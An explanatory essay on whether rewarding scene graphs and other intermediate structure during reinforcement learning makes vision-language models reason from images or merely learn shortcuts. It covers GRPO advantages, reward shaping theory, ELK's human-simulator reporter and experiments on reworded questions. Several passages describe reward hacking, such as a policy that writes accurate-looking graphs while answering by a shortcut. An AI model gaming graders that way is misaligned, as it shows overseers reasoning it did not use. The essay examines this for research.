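# Does Rewarding Intermediate Structured Reasoning Improve Understanding or Only Surface Matching?

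## What is rewarded, and how understanding can be tested

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models use it heavily to improve reasoning about mathematics, code and images, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. But a score for the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. Some researchers therefore also score what the model writes before its answer, such as a list of the objects in a picture and their positions. They expect this to make the model rely more on the structure of the problem and less on rules that only happen to work. Sceptics reply that a model can learn to write good-looking structure and still reach its answers by other means.

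### One question, three kinds of response

Take a photograph of a laid table and the question "Is the cup left of the plate?" A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, may reply with the single word "Yes". It may instead write a few sentences first: the cup stands near the window, the plate is in the middle of the table, so the cup is on the left; yes. Text that a model writes before its final answer goes by the name chain of thought. Or the model may write something closer to a database entry:

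```
cup,   box (120, 200, 180, 270)
plate, box (260, 210, 420, 290)
cup - left of - plate
Answer: yes
```

The first three lines form a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image (the nodes), often with their positions, and the relations between them (the edges). Each box gives the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners, so a program can check the third line. The center of the cup is 150 pixels from the left edge of the image, and the center of the plate is 340 pixels from it.

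The relations carry information that a list of objects lacks. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog", which have the same objects and verb but describe different scenes. Human annotators described the dataset's more than 100,000 photographs with an average of 21 objects and 18 pairwise relations each. Researchers have since used the dataset to train models to write their own graphs. *SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) built its training questions from it. Its model first describes the image, then writes a graph of only the objects that matter to the question, then reasons in prose, then answers.

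### Rewarding, prompting and imitating

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If the cup really is left of the plate, all three replies above earn 1 point, and so would a lucky guess of "yes". An intermediate reward is a training score for something the model writes before the answer, such as a scene graph, a reasoning step or a description. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two, describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to game where the checker is trustworthy, but sparse, because they don't show which steps helped. Scoring single steps gives more frequent feedback, but the scores often come from a second trained model, which makes errors too. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a grader that rewards plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while making it less reliable.

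The reward depends on what the grader compares the structure with. Batra and colleagues use the human-made graphs. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference graph at this stage. The model writes a graph while it has the image, then receives only the graph and the question. The graph earns a reward if the model still answers correctly, and a shorter graph earns more. This rewards usefulness directly, but a graph that merely contains the answer would pass as easily as one that records the scene. For the cup question, the line "cup - left of - plate" is practically the answer.

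A model can also produce a scene graph without being rewarded for it. The survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) places scene graphs among the methods used at answer time, where instructions elicit a graph and the model is unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning does change the model, by training it to imitate example outputs, but it makes the example text more likely whether or not that text helps produce the answer. *SCOUT* (2026), which rewards a structured chain of thought on spatial questions, cites as a reason for going beyond imitation that it tends to lead to rote memorization.

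Many projects train a model to imitate examples before rewarding it, which makes their results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues first fine-tune on about 9,000 questions for which a larger model wrote descriptions, graphs and reasoning, including explanations of why the wrong options fail. They add rewards only afterwards, so if the finished model beats the original, either stage may be responsible. Isolating the effect of the intermediate reward requires an outcome-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same data without that reward. Ideally the baseline also writes a graph, since writing one may itself help. Many reward schemes also include a small reward for format. The one that Chen and colleagues use is given whenever the required sections appear in order, whatever they contain, so it ensures that a graph is present but not that it is correct.

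### How GRPO turns scores into learning

The usual algorithm for such training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical language models, introduced. The model responds to one question several times, a grader scores each response, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. The result of that comparison is the response's advantage:

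advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

Suppose the model answers the cup question four times and gets it right twice, so the outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5. Their standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the number of responses, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does. Now suppose a grader scores the four scene graphs at 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and we add half of each score to the corresponding reward. The mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation to about 0.52.

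| Response | Answer | Graph score | Outcome reward | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 1 | +1 | 1.4 | +1.25 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +0.67 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.67 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.25 |

The outcome reward reinforces responses 1 and 2 equally, although only one of them described the picture well. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) makes the general point that all correct responses in a group share one advantage, however the model reached them. The graph score distinguishes between responses 1 and 2. It also reduces the penalty on response 3, which described the scene correctly but gave the wrong answer.

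The two schemes differ most on questions that the model already answers well. If all four answers are right, every outcome reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the learning signal from a question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With four responses, that is 0.5 for an even split, about 0.43 for three against one, and zero for a unanimous group. Unanimous groups are common. When He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, the signal collapsed completely in 28 to 45 percent of training batches.

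With graph scores added, the rewards in the unanimous group become 1.4, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.1. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training on this group therefore continues, based only on differences in graph quality.

These advantages are as large as those that separated right answers from wrong ones in the first example, although the rewards differ by only 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so using a tenth of the graph score instead of half would give practically the same result. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information. In a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 yield the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the better response met one criterion in the first case and both in the second. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately before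 adding them, and Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2 percent from doing this.

A group whose four answers are all wrong is more worrying. Its rewards of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 also produce advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the model learns to write better graphs followed by wrong answers. Correctness gating, which gives the intermediate reward only when the final answer is right, prevents this by reducing all four rewards, and therefore the advantages, to zero. Lowering the weight of the graph score is less effective. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models often maximise the easy one whatever its weight, and that making the easy reward conditional on the hard one works better.

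In the basic version of GRPO, a response's advantage applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in it. A high graph score therefore reinforces the reasoning and answer that follow the graph as much as the graph itself, whether or not they use it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant for step-by-step scores, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This gives more precise feedback about where the response went well, but it still doesn't force later text to use earlier text.

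### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many different failures under the name shortcut learning. In one, a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

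Their toy example shows why such rules are hard to detect. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to judge by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test drawn from the same source can distinguish these rules. A test that varies the size of the objects would detect a network that counts pixels, but not one that relies on location.

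The cup question has the same problem. Suppose the object named first is the one on the left in most training questions. A model can then answer "yes" without using the image and receive the outcome reward most of the time. Rewarding accurate boxes and relations may not prevent this. The model needs the image to place the cup correctly, but it could learn to do so and still answer from the question's wording.

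### What "understanding" could mean

Whether a model that passes its tests understands anything depends partly on what "understands" means. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-technology researchers in which 51 percent agreed, and 49 percent disagreed, that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Those who agree tend to point to performance, while those who disagree hold that such models have learned the form of language without the experience that gives it meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer connect human understanding with concepts, by which they mean compact causal models of the world that let people predict, generalise and reason about what would happen if things were different. They also challenge the sceptics by asking whether it would still make sense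 to call huge systems of correlations shortcuts if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal reason for caution about test scores. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. Correct answers are evidence that a model understands a concept only if its possible misunderstandings resemble human ones. Otherwise, a model can answer every question that would convince an examiner and still lack the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

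Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define, drawing 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After giving a correct definition, they failed on 40 percent of the tasks that required them to produce an example and 40 percent of those that required them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates describe old systems. Whatever the rates, a correct definition doesn't prove that a model can use the concept, and a correct scene graph likewise doesn't prove that a model used the graph to reach its answer. We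 would assume that a person who drew the graph and then answered correctly had used it, but for a model this has to be shown.

Neither side of the debate provides a way to measure understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that the survey by Mitchell and Krakauer neither defines understanding nor offers a way to evaluate it, and proposes an approach based on questions and their answers. The experiments on intermediate rewards similarly test for particular abilities that would come from understanding but not from a shortcut.

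### Four tests

The easiest test is to reword the question without changing the problem. "Is the plate right of the cup?" must get the same answer as the original question, and "Is the plate left of the cup?" the opposite one. Mitchell and Krakauer recount how the language model BERT failed a test of this sort. It had come close to human performance on a task that requires choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the dataset so that these cues no longer worked, BERT fell to roughly chance. A model that passes has not relied on the cues that the new wording removed, but it may rely on others, just as the location rule survives a change of size. If its training included many paraphrases, it may have learned those too.

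Testing a model on larger problems than it saw in training makes memorised cases less useful. Researchers can train a model on pictures with two objects and test it on pictures with ten, or on questions that chain several relations together. Success suggests that the model has learned a procedure it can repeat, rather than a list of patterns. But some shortcuts also carry over to larger problems, such as the rule that the object named first is furthest left, which can be as accurate with ten objects as with two. The test also can't show whether the procedure runs through the written text or somewhere inside the network. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may understand the problem but fail through accumulated errors. If it reads single relations correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time.

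A more ambitious test is whether training improves performance on other tasks. For example, a model trained on spatial relations might also get better at reading charts. If it does, training probably changed something of wider use rather than teaching a trick specific to the training questions. It is much harder to establish what changed, because better use of the image and a tidier answer format would both produce transfer. In the original GRPO experiments, reinforcement learning used questions related to only two mathematics benchmarks, and the model improved on all the other benchmarks too. On those two benchmarks, *DeepSeekMath* found that training raised how often the majority of several sampled answers was right, but not how often at least one was. The paper interprets this to mean that right answers the model could already produce became more frequent, without a gain in fundamental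 ability, so transfer may involve little new understanding.

Good results on new wordings, longer problems and other tasks don't show whether the model uses the graph it writes. An experimenter can test this by stopping the model after the scene graph, changing "cup - left of - plate" to "cup - right of - plate", and letting the model finish. If the answer flips to "no", but stays the same after an irrelevant edit, such as one to the position of a fork, then the answer depends on the written structure. Without the second edit as a control, a flip might only mean that any disturbance throws the model off. Even dependence doesn't establish understanding, since a model could fill in the relation by a shortcut and then copy it into the answer. Failing the test doesn't settle much either while the image remains available, because a model that overrides a false line and answers from the picture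 has arguably done the better thing. Hiding the image, as Chen and colleagues do when they score their graphs, prevents this but tests the model in a situation it would not normally face.

A model might generalise to every shifted test (one that changes the wording, difficulty or type of question so that a shortcut stops working) while ignoring the graph it writes. The graph reward would then have improved something during training, perhaps perception, and left the written graph as a by-product. Another model might depend on its graph completely but write poor graphs for unfamiliar pictures. Showing that rewarding structure made a model reason better from that structure therefore requires tests of both dependence and generalisation, and an outcome-only baseline that does worse on them.

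## The argument for grading intermediate structure, and what it assumes

People who reward scene graphs expect a model that has to describe a picture correctly to also base its answers on the picture. That expectation depends on five premises, any of which can be false while the others hold, and each needs its own experiment.

1. An outcome reward leaves the route to the answer open, so a shortcut can earn as much as sound reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of graders for mathematical solutions, calls false positives (here, right answers reached by wrong reasoning) the main weakness of checking only the final answer. Researchers can test the premise by training a model on outcomes alone and then giving it a shifted test.
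2. Grading a structure rules out some bad routes. A model that never uses the image can't place the boxes, for example. To test this, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the graph reward makes the model less likely to adopt it than an outcome-only baseline.
3. The score measures whether the structure is right. People or an independent program can re-mark a sample of graphs, preferably from late in training, when reward hacking has had the most time to develop.
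4. The answer depends on the structure. Editing the graph and letting the model finish tests this.
5. What the model learns carries over to new cases. This needs new wordings, larger problems and other tasks, again with an outcome-only baseline.

Dependence is the premise that a graph reward does least to enforce, as a small example shows.

### Three policies and their rewards

A policy is the rule a model uses to turn a question into a response. Suppose that in 90 percent of questions like the one about the cup and the plate, the object named first is on the left. Training might end at any of three policies. The image policy finds the objects, writes a graph and answers from it. It sometimes misreads the picture, so it is right 88 percent of the time, and its graphs score 0.8 on average. The shortcut policy always answers "yes", which is right 90 percent of the time, and writes inaccurate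 graphs that score 0.3. The mixed policy writes the same graphs as the image policy but always answers "yes", regardless of what they contain.

The total reward below is the accuracy plus half the graph score. The gated total includes the graph score only when the answer is right.

| Policy | Accuracy | Graph score | Total reward | Gated total | Accuracy on shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
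| Image | 88% | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 88% |
| Shortcut | 90% | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 50% |
| Mixed | 90% | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 50% |

An outcome reward alone ranks the shortcut policy above the image policy, 0.90 to 0.88. Adding the graph reward reverses this by a wide margin, as its supporters say it should, and any weight above 0.04 would have been enough. But the mixed policy earns more reward than either. On a shifted test where the object named first is on the left only half the time, the mixed policy and the plain shortcut both fall to 50 percent accuracy. The mixed policy's graphs still score 0.8 there, so monitoring only graph quality would not reveal the failure.

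The mixed policy is also easy to reach. A model that already uses the shortcut can raise its reward from 1.05 to 1.30 by improving only its graphs. Each small improvement raises the reward without reducing accuracy. Switching from the mixed policy to the image policy would then lower the reward by 0.02.

### What would change the order

Increasing the weight on the graph score doesn't change the ranking of the image and mixed policies. Both produce the same graphs and get the same graph reward, so their total rewards differ only because of accuracy. Correctness gating, which Batra and colleagues use in SpatialThinker, also preserves the ranking, at 1.23 against 1.26.

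Those gated figures are calculated on the assumption that a policy's graphs are equally good whether its answer is right or wrong. That is reasonable for the mixed policy, whose answers don't depend on its graphs, but less so for the image policy, because bad graphs cause its wrong answers. If the image policy's graphs average 0.8 overall but less than one third on the questions it gets wrong, its gated total exceeds 1.26 and it beats the mixed policy. Gating can favour a policy that uses its graph, but only slightly. The image policy's gated total can't exceed 1.28, and a mixed policy whose shortcut worked 92 percent of the time would score 1.29.

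Changing the training questions works better. If more than 5 percent of them came from the shifted test, the shortcut's accuracy would drop below 88 percent and the image policy would get the highest reward. This would be true even with the outcome reward alone, so the improvement would come from the data.

Supporters have a better reply, that the image policy's accuracy can improve. A graph reward trains the model to locate objects, and locating them better makes a policy that answers from its graph more accurate. If its accuracy rose from 88 to 92 percent, its total would be at least 1.32. The mixed policy gains no accuracy from better boxes. Only experiments can settle whether this happens in practice, which depends on how much perception was limiting the model and how good the available shortcut is.

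A designer could also have a program, rather than the model, compute the answer from the boxes. This guarantees that the answer depends on the boxes, but it works only for questions that a program can answer from a graph.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

AI safety research has a well-known version of the same problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another, the reporter, answers questions about what is going on, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

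Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator takes its answer from the predictor's representation of events, while the human simulator infers what a person watching the video would believe. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way that no viewer could notice. The predictor must represent the tampering to forecast the picture, so the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

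A scene graph can be either sort of report. The image policy's graph shows what its answer is based on. The mixed policy's graph contains what an annotator would have written, regardless of what its answer is based on, and a grader that compares graphs with annotations can't distinguish the two. The parallel with the human simulator is imperfect, because the mixed policy's graph is at least true of the picture, while the human simulator's report is false whenever the video misleads people.

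Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favour the direct translator, and look for a case where each would fail. Penalising complexity could help because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but as the predictor grows, translating its concepts into human ones may become even more complicated than that model. Penalising computation time might help because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, and they found the counterexample to this proposal less conclusive. They also suggest comparing answers across many inputs, since a reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it may leave a suspicious pattern. Because they reject a proposal once they find one plausible failure, their method shows that training can produce the wrong reporter but doesn't estimate how often it would.

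The Alignment Research Center's later *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would believe. In the toy example, a reward for answers that change when the graph changes would have the same weakness, because a model could change its answer in response to irrelevant details of the graph. The reward would therefore need control edits, as the test for dependence does.

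### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The trouble in the toy example comes from adding a reward that alters which policy earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. They described learning as movement between states, such as positions on a board or stages of a response, and considered an extra reward for each move of this form:

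added reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is called the potential and can be any function that assigns a number to each state. If the discount factor γ is 1, meaning later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the terms cancel and the extra reward over a whole episode adds up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All policies start from the same state, so if every end state has a potential of zero, the extra reward shifts every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds even when the potential is a poor guide, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the problem.

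Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, uses a simulated bicycle from a 1998 experiment to show what can otherwise go wrong. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. With a potential that rises towards the goal, the bicycle loses exactly as much reward when it rides away as it gains when it rides back.

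A graph reward of this form would give the image policy 0.4, on average, when it finished its graph, and subtract 0.4 when it answered. The three policies' totals would return to 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90. Such a reward can't create a preference for the mixed policy over the image policy, but it also can't remove the preference for the shortcut. The graph reward in the toy example never subtracts the 0.4. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't be collected repeatedly, but can still change which behavior training favors.

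A graph reward added to defeat a shortcut is meant to change the ranking, so it cannot keep the guarantee. The grader's errors then matter much more, because the graph score becomes part of what training maximises.

A potential can make learning faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a potential has the same effect as giving the learner better initial estimates of each action's value. Basic GRPO would not get this benefit because it uses one total reward per response, and the added terms cancel in that total.

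Recent papers on language models apply the theory with varying care. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, defines the potential as whether the model could answer correctly if it stopped at a given point. According to its appendix, GRPO's normalisation departs from the theorem's conditions, so the theorem supports the form of the reward but doesn't guarantee the result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which scores the steps of computer-checked proofs, likewise uses potentials as a guide to what a good score should look like. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims more, that its bonus for good reasoning leaves the best policy unchanged. But the theorem doesn't cover this bonus, because the potential for a finished response is the bonus itself, which isn't zero. The bonus can therefore reorder policies,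 as the graph score does in the toy example.

### Learning from worked traces

A graph reward has to supply information that the answers lack if it is to do more than speed up training. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measured how much information a written trace can add. They studied supervised learning, where the learner sees example questions with correct answers and traces, and looks for a rule that reproduces both. The learner is then tested only on its answers.

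Suppose a wrong rule gives the right answer on 99 percent of questions but writes the right trace on only half of them, always going wrong in the trace when it goes wrong in the answer. A learner who sees only answers needs 459 examples to have a 99 percent chance of catching the rule in a mistake. A learner who also sees traces needs 7. Altabaa and colleagues generalise this with a quantity they call CoT information:

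CoT information at ε = the smallest value of −log P(same trace and same answer)

P is the probability that a rule agrees with the correct one on a random question. The minimum covers all the candidate rules that answer more than a fraction ε of questions wrongly, so the hardest rule to catch sets the value. If there are N candidates and the learner may fail with probability δ, this many examples are enough:

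examples = (log N + log(1/δ)) / CoT information at ε

With answers alone, ε replaces CoT information in the formula. CoT information is never smaller than ε, so in this setting traces can't hurt, and they may help a great deal. In one simulation, the rules were small automata that accepted or rejected ten-symbol strings, and the trace listed the states the automaton passed through. The theory predicted that traces would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and the measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. With another family of rules, the predicted reduction was 6-fold and the measured reduction was about 5-fold.

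The advantage of training on full traces can also grow with their length. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) summarises results for models that apply one rule at every step. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps when training uses only answers, but grows at most logarithmically when it uses full traces. A 2026 result by Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran removes the growth for full traces but adds a factor that depends on the class of rules.

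None of this distinguishes two rules that give the same answers everywhere, because the minimum includes only rules whose answers are wrong often enough. But Altabaa and colleagues also consider the case where the test questions differ from the training questions. The minimum then covers the rules that fail on the test, while P still refers to training. If the learner sees only answers, no number of examples will rule out a shortcut that answers every training question correctly, but traces can. This is the best formal support for the claim that grading structure rules out bad routes.

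The argument doesn't extend to the mixed policy, which writes perfect traces but answers every training question correctly by a shortcut. This policy agrees with the correct rule on everything the learner sees, so CoT information is zero and no number of examples is enough to tell the two apart. Altabaa and colleagues give a related example, in which any way of writing traces can be paired with any way of answering, and show that traces then give no advantage. In both of their simulations, the answer depends on the trace by definition. In one, an automaton accepts a string if its last state is the accepting one, and in the other, the answer is the last symbol of the trace. The large gains therefore come from problems where this dependence is guaranteed, whereas a language model that writes a scene graph isn't guaranteed to base its answer on the graph.

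The formula also assumes that some candidate rule gets every trace and every answer right. When this assumption fails, traces can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule gets every answer right but no rule ever reproduces the traces. If an example counts as correct only when both parts match, every rule fails on every example, and the learner can't tell the good rule from the rest. Scene graphs could come close to this if annotators chose fairly arbitrarily which objects to list and the grader required an exact match. Giving partial credit avoids the extreme case.

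### When scores for single steps add little

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning from a total score for the whole response is statistically no harder than learning from a score for every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

Their method fits a score for each step so that the scores in each recorded response add up to its total, and then trains on the fitted scores as if they were real. The resulting error in a policy's estimated reward is at most a constant times

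H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded responses, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the policy takes any single step than the recorded data do. Earlier analyses seemed to need coverage of whole sequences, which is much more demanding. Suppose the recorded responses choose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the best policy always chooses the first. It takes any given step only twice as often as the data do, but it produces its complete sequence about a million times as often.

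This advantage largely disappears for a model that writes text. The state at each point is everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of sequences. Their result is also about recorded data, whereas GRPO generates new responses as it trains.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step scores, and this assumption matters more for scene graphs. Under it, scoring the steps only divides up a total the learner already has, whereas comparison with a human-made graph adds facts about the picture that a "yes" or "no" doesn't contain. The theorem therefore can't show that outcomes make such a comparison unnecessary, but it does weaken the more general claim that feedback on steps must be better because it is more detailed.

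Polynomial factors can also be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that learning to verify a chain of n steps takes about n/ln n times fewer examples when each step has its own label. That factor is roughly 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible because a factor of this size is polynomial, but it would make a noticeable difference to the cost of labeling.

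Jia and colleagues also studied a popular way to score steps without human labels, in which a model finishes the response many times from a given point to see how often it succeeds. If a step's score is the expected outcome after it, training can settle on a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. If the score is instead the step's improvement over the model's average outcome from the same point, the best policy is unchanged. This improvement is also called an advantage, but it compares a step with the alternatives at that point, whereas GRPO's advantage compares whole responses. The improvements over a response add up, on average, to the policy's expected outcome minus a constant, much as potentials cancel.

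Under this scoring, a scene graph earns credit only if it makes a right answer more likely. When the model that finishes the responses ignores graphs, every graph scores zero, so the mixed policy earns no credit for its accurate boxes. But the policy that is right most often on the training questions still gets the highest total, and in the toy example that policy uses a shortcut, with 90 percent correct against 88 percent.

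## Two studies of outcome rewards on image questions, one finding robustness and one finding shortcuts

In the toy example, an outcome reward favoured a shortcut because the shortcut was right slightly more often than the policy that used the image. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether the same thing happens in training on real images. In one, a vision-language model trained with an outcome reward handled reworded questions better than a model trained by imitation. In the other, an outcome reward led to empty reasoning and small gains, and adding a reward for describing the image worked much better. The first study also tested scene graphs, but only as a prompt.

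### Scene graphs as a prompt

Ji, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, began with a two-step prompting method. The first prompt gives the model the image and question and asks for a scene graph of the relevant objects, their attributes and their relationships. The second also includes this graph and asks for the answer.

They tested the method on CV-Bench, which has four types of question: counting, spatial relations, depth (which of two objects is nearer the camera) and distance (which of two objects is nearer to a third). The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the graph and then with it.

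| Model | Counting | Relations | Depth | Distance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.8 → 64.2 | 63.2 → 73.7 | 66.3 → 66.2 | 64.7 → 69.0 | 60.5 → 68.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 54.4 → 67.6 | 55.1 → 74.9 | 74.0 → 89.2 | 31.3 → 73.5 | 53.8 → 75.7 |
| PaLI-Gemma2 3B | 64.0 → 36.8 | 77.1 → 62.1 | 51.8 → 63.0 | 14.8 → 52.5 | 52.2 → 53.6 |
| PaLI-Gemma2 3B, fine-tuned | 65.1 → 40.1 | 80.9 → 66.0 | 61.7 → 53.5 | 59.5 → 68.7 | 66.8 → 57.1 |

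Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-4-Scout both improved a good deal. (Another table in the paper swaps their totals, but the scores by question type confirm the totals given here.) Llama's gain on distance questions is somewhat suspicious because it started at 31.3 percent, and guessing would score about 50. A model that scores so far below chance may be giving answers that the scoring program can't parse. A prompt that corrects the format would raise the score without improving spatial reasoning.

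The much smaller PaLI-Gemma2 gained little overall. After supervised fine-tuning on spatial questions, it lost almost 10 points when it had to write a graph, mainly on counting and relations. Ji and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a small model trained to give short answers writes poor graphs, which then lead to wrong answers.

It is also unclear how much of the larger models' gains came from the graph. The first reply often contained the answer already, so the second request mainly reformatted it for a program to mark. When Ji and colleagues asked for the graph and the answer in a single prompt, accuracy fell. When they showed the model complete worked examples, it changed only the answer and copied the example graphs almost word for word, so its graphs had nothing to do with the picture. They call this kind of behavior reward hacking, although prompting involves no reward.

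Other kinds of intermediate text did worse. Adding program-like or symbolic reasoning to the scene-graph prompt lowered Llama-4-Scout's score to between 47.8 and 51.6 percent, below its score with no graph. Asking models to think before answering didn't help and sometimes lowered performance. Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, later found that ordinary chain-of-thought prompts consistently lowered accuracy across 17 models and 13 spatial benchmarks. The models also invented visual details when there was no image.

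In a preliminary test, Ji and colleagues supplied the structured description themselves, using computer-generated scenes of simple solids for which the dataset lists every object's shape, color, size and relations. The model answered 47.1 percent of questions correctly from the image alone, 48.8 percent from the image and description together, and 52.3 percent from the description alone. Adding an accurate description to the image therefore helped very little.

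### Training on answers alone

In a separate reinforcement learning experiment in the same study, Ji and colleagues trained PaLI-Gemma2 to answer without writing any reasoning first, because chains of thought had not helped. The model wrote no scene graph during this training, so there was no structure to reward.

Their first attempt with GRPO adjusted only a small part of the network and raised the CV-Bench score from 52.2 to 54.8 percent. In many groups, every response earned the same reward, which left nothing to learn from. The second attempt adjusted more of the network and focused on questions where the responses earned different rewards. It reached 72.4 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

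With four attempts per question, the order reversed. The fine-tuned model got at least one answer right on 84.2 percent of questions and the GRPO model on 81.3 percent. As in the original GRPO experiments on mathematics, GRPO training seems to have made right answers more frequent on questions the model could already solve, rather than enabling it to solve new ones.

### From "closer" to "farther"

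Most of the training questions about depth and distance asked which object was closer. To see whether the models had come to rely on this wording, Ji and colleagues kept the images and asked which object was farther away.

| Model | Distance, "closer" | Distance, "farther" | Depth, "closer" | Depth, "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 5.8% | 51.8% | 59.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.5% | 47.5% | 61.7% | 56.3% |
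| GRPO | 62.7% | 59.5% | 76.3% | 70.5% |

The fine-tuned model lost 12.0 points on distance questions, while the GRPO model lost only 3.2. Their losses on depth questions were nearly equal, at 5.3 and 5.8 points. With 600 questions of each type, chance moves a score by about 2 points either way, so the depth results don't show that either method was more robust to the new wording. The paper emphasises a figure of "+19.5%" for GRPO on the reworded depth questions, which is a relative improvement over the untrained model, from 59.0 to 70.5 percent, or 11.5 points. This figure measures how well the GRPO model did on the new questions, not how much its score dropped when the wording changed.

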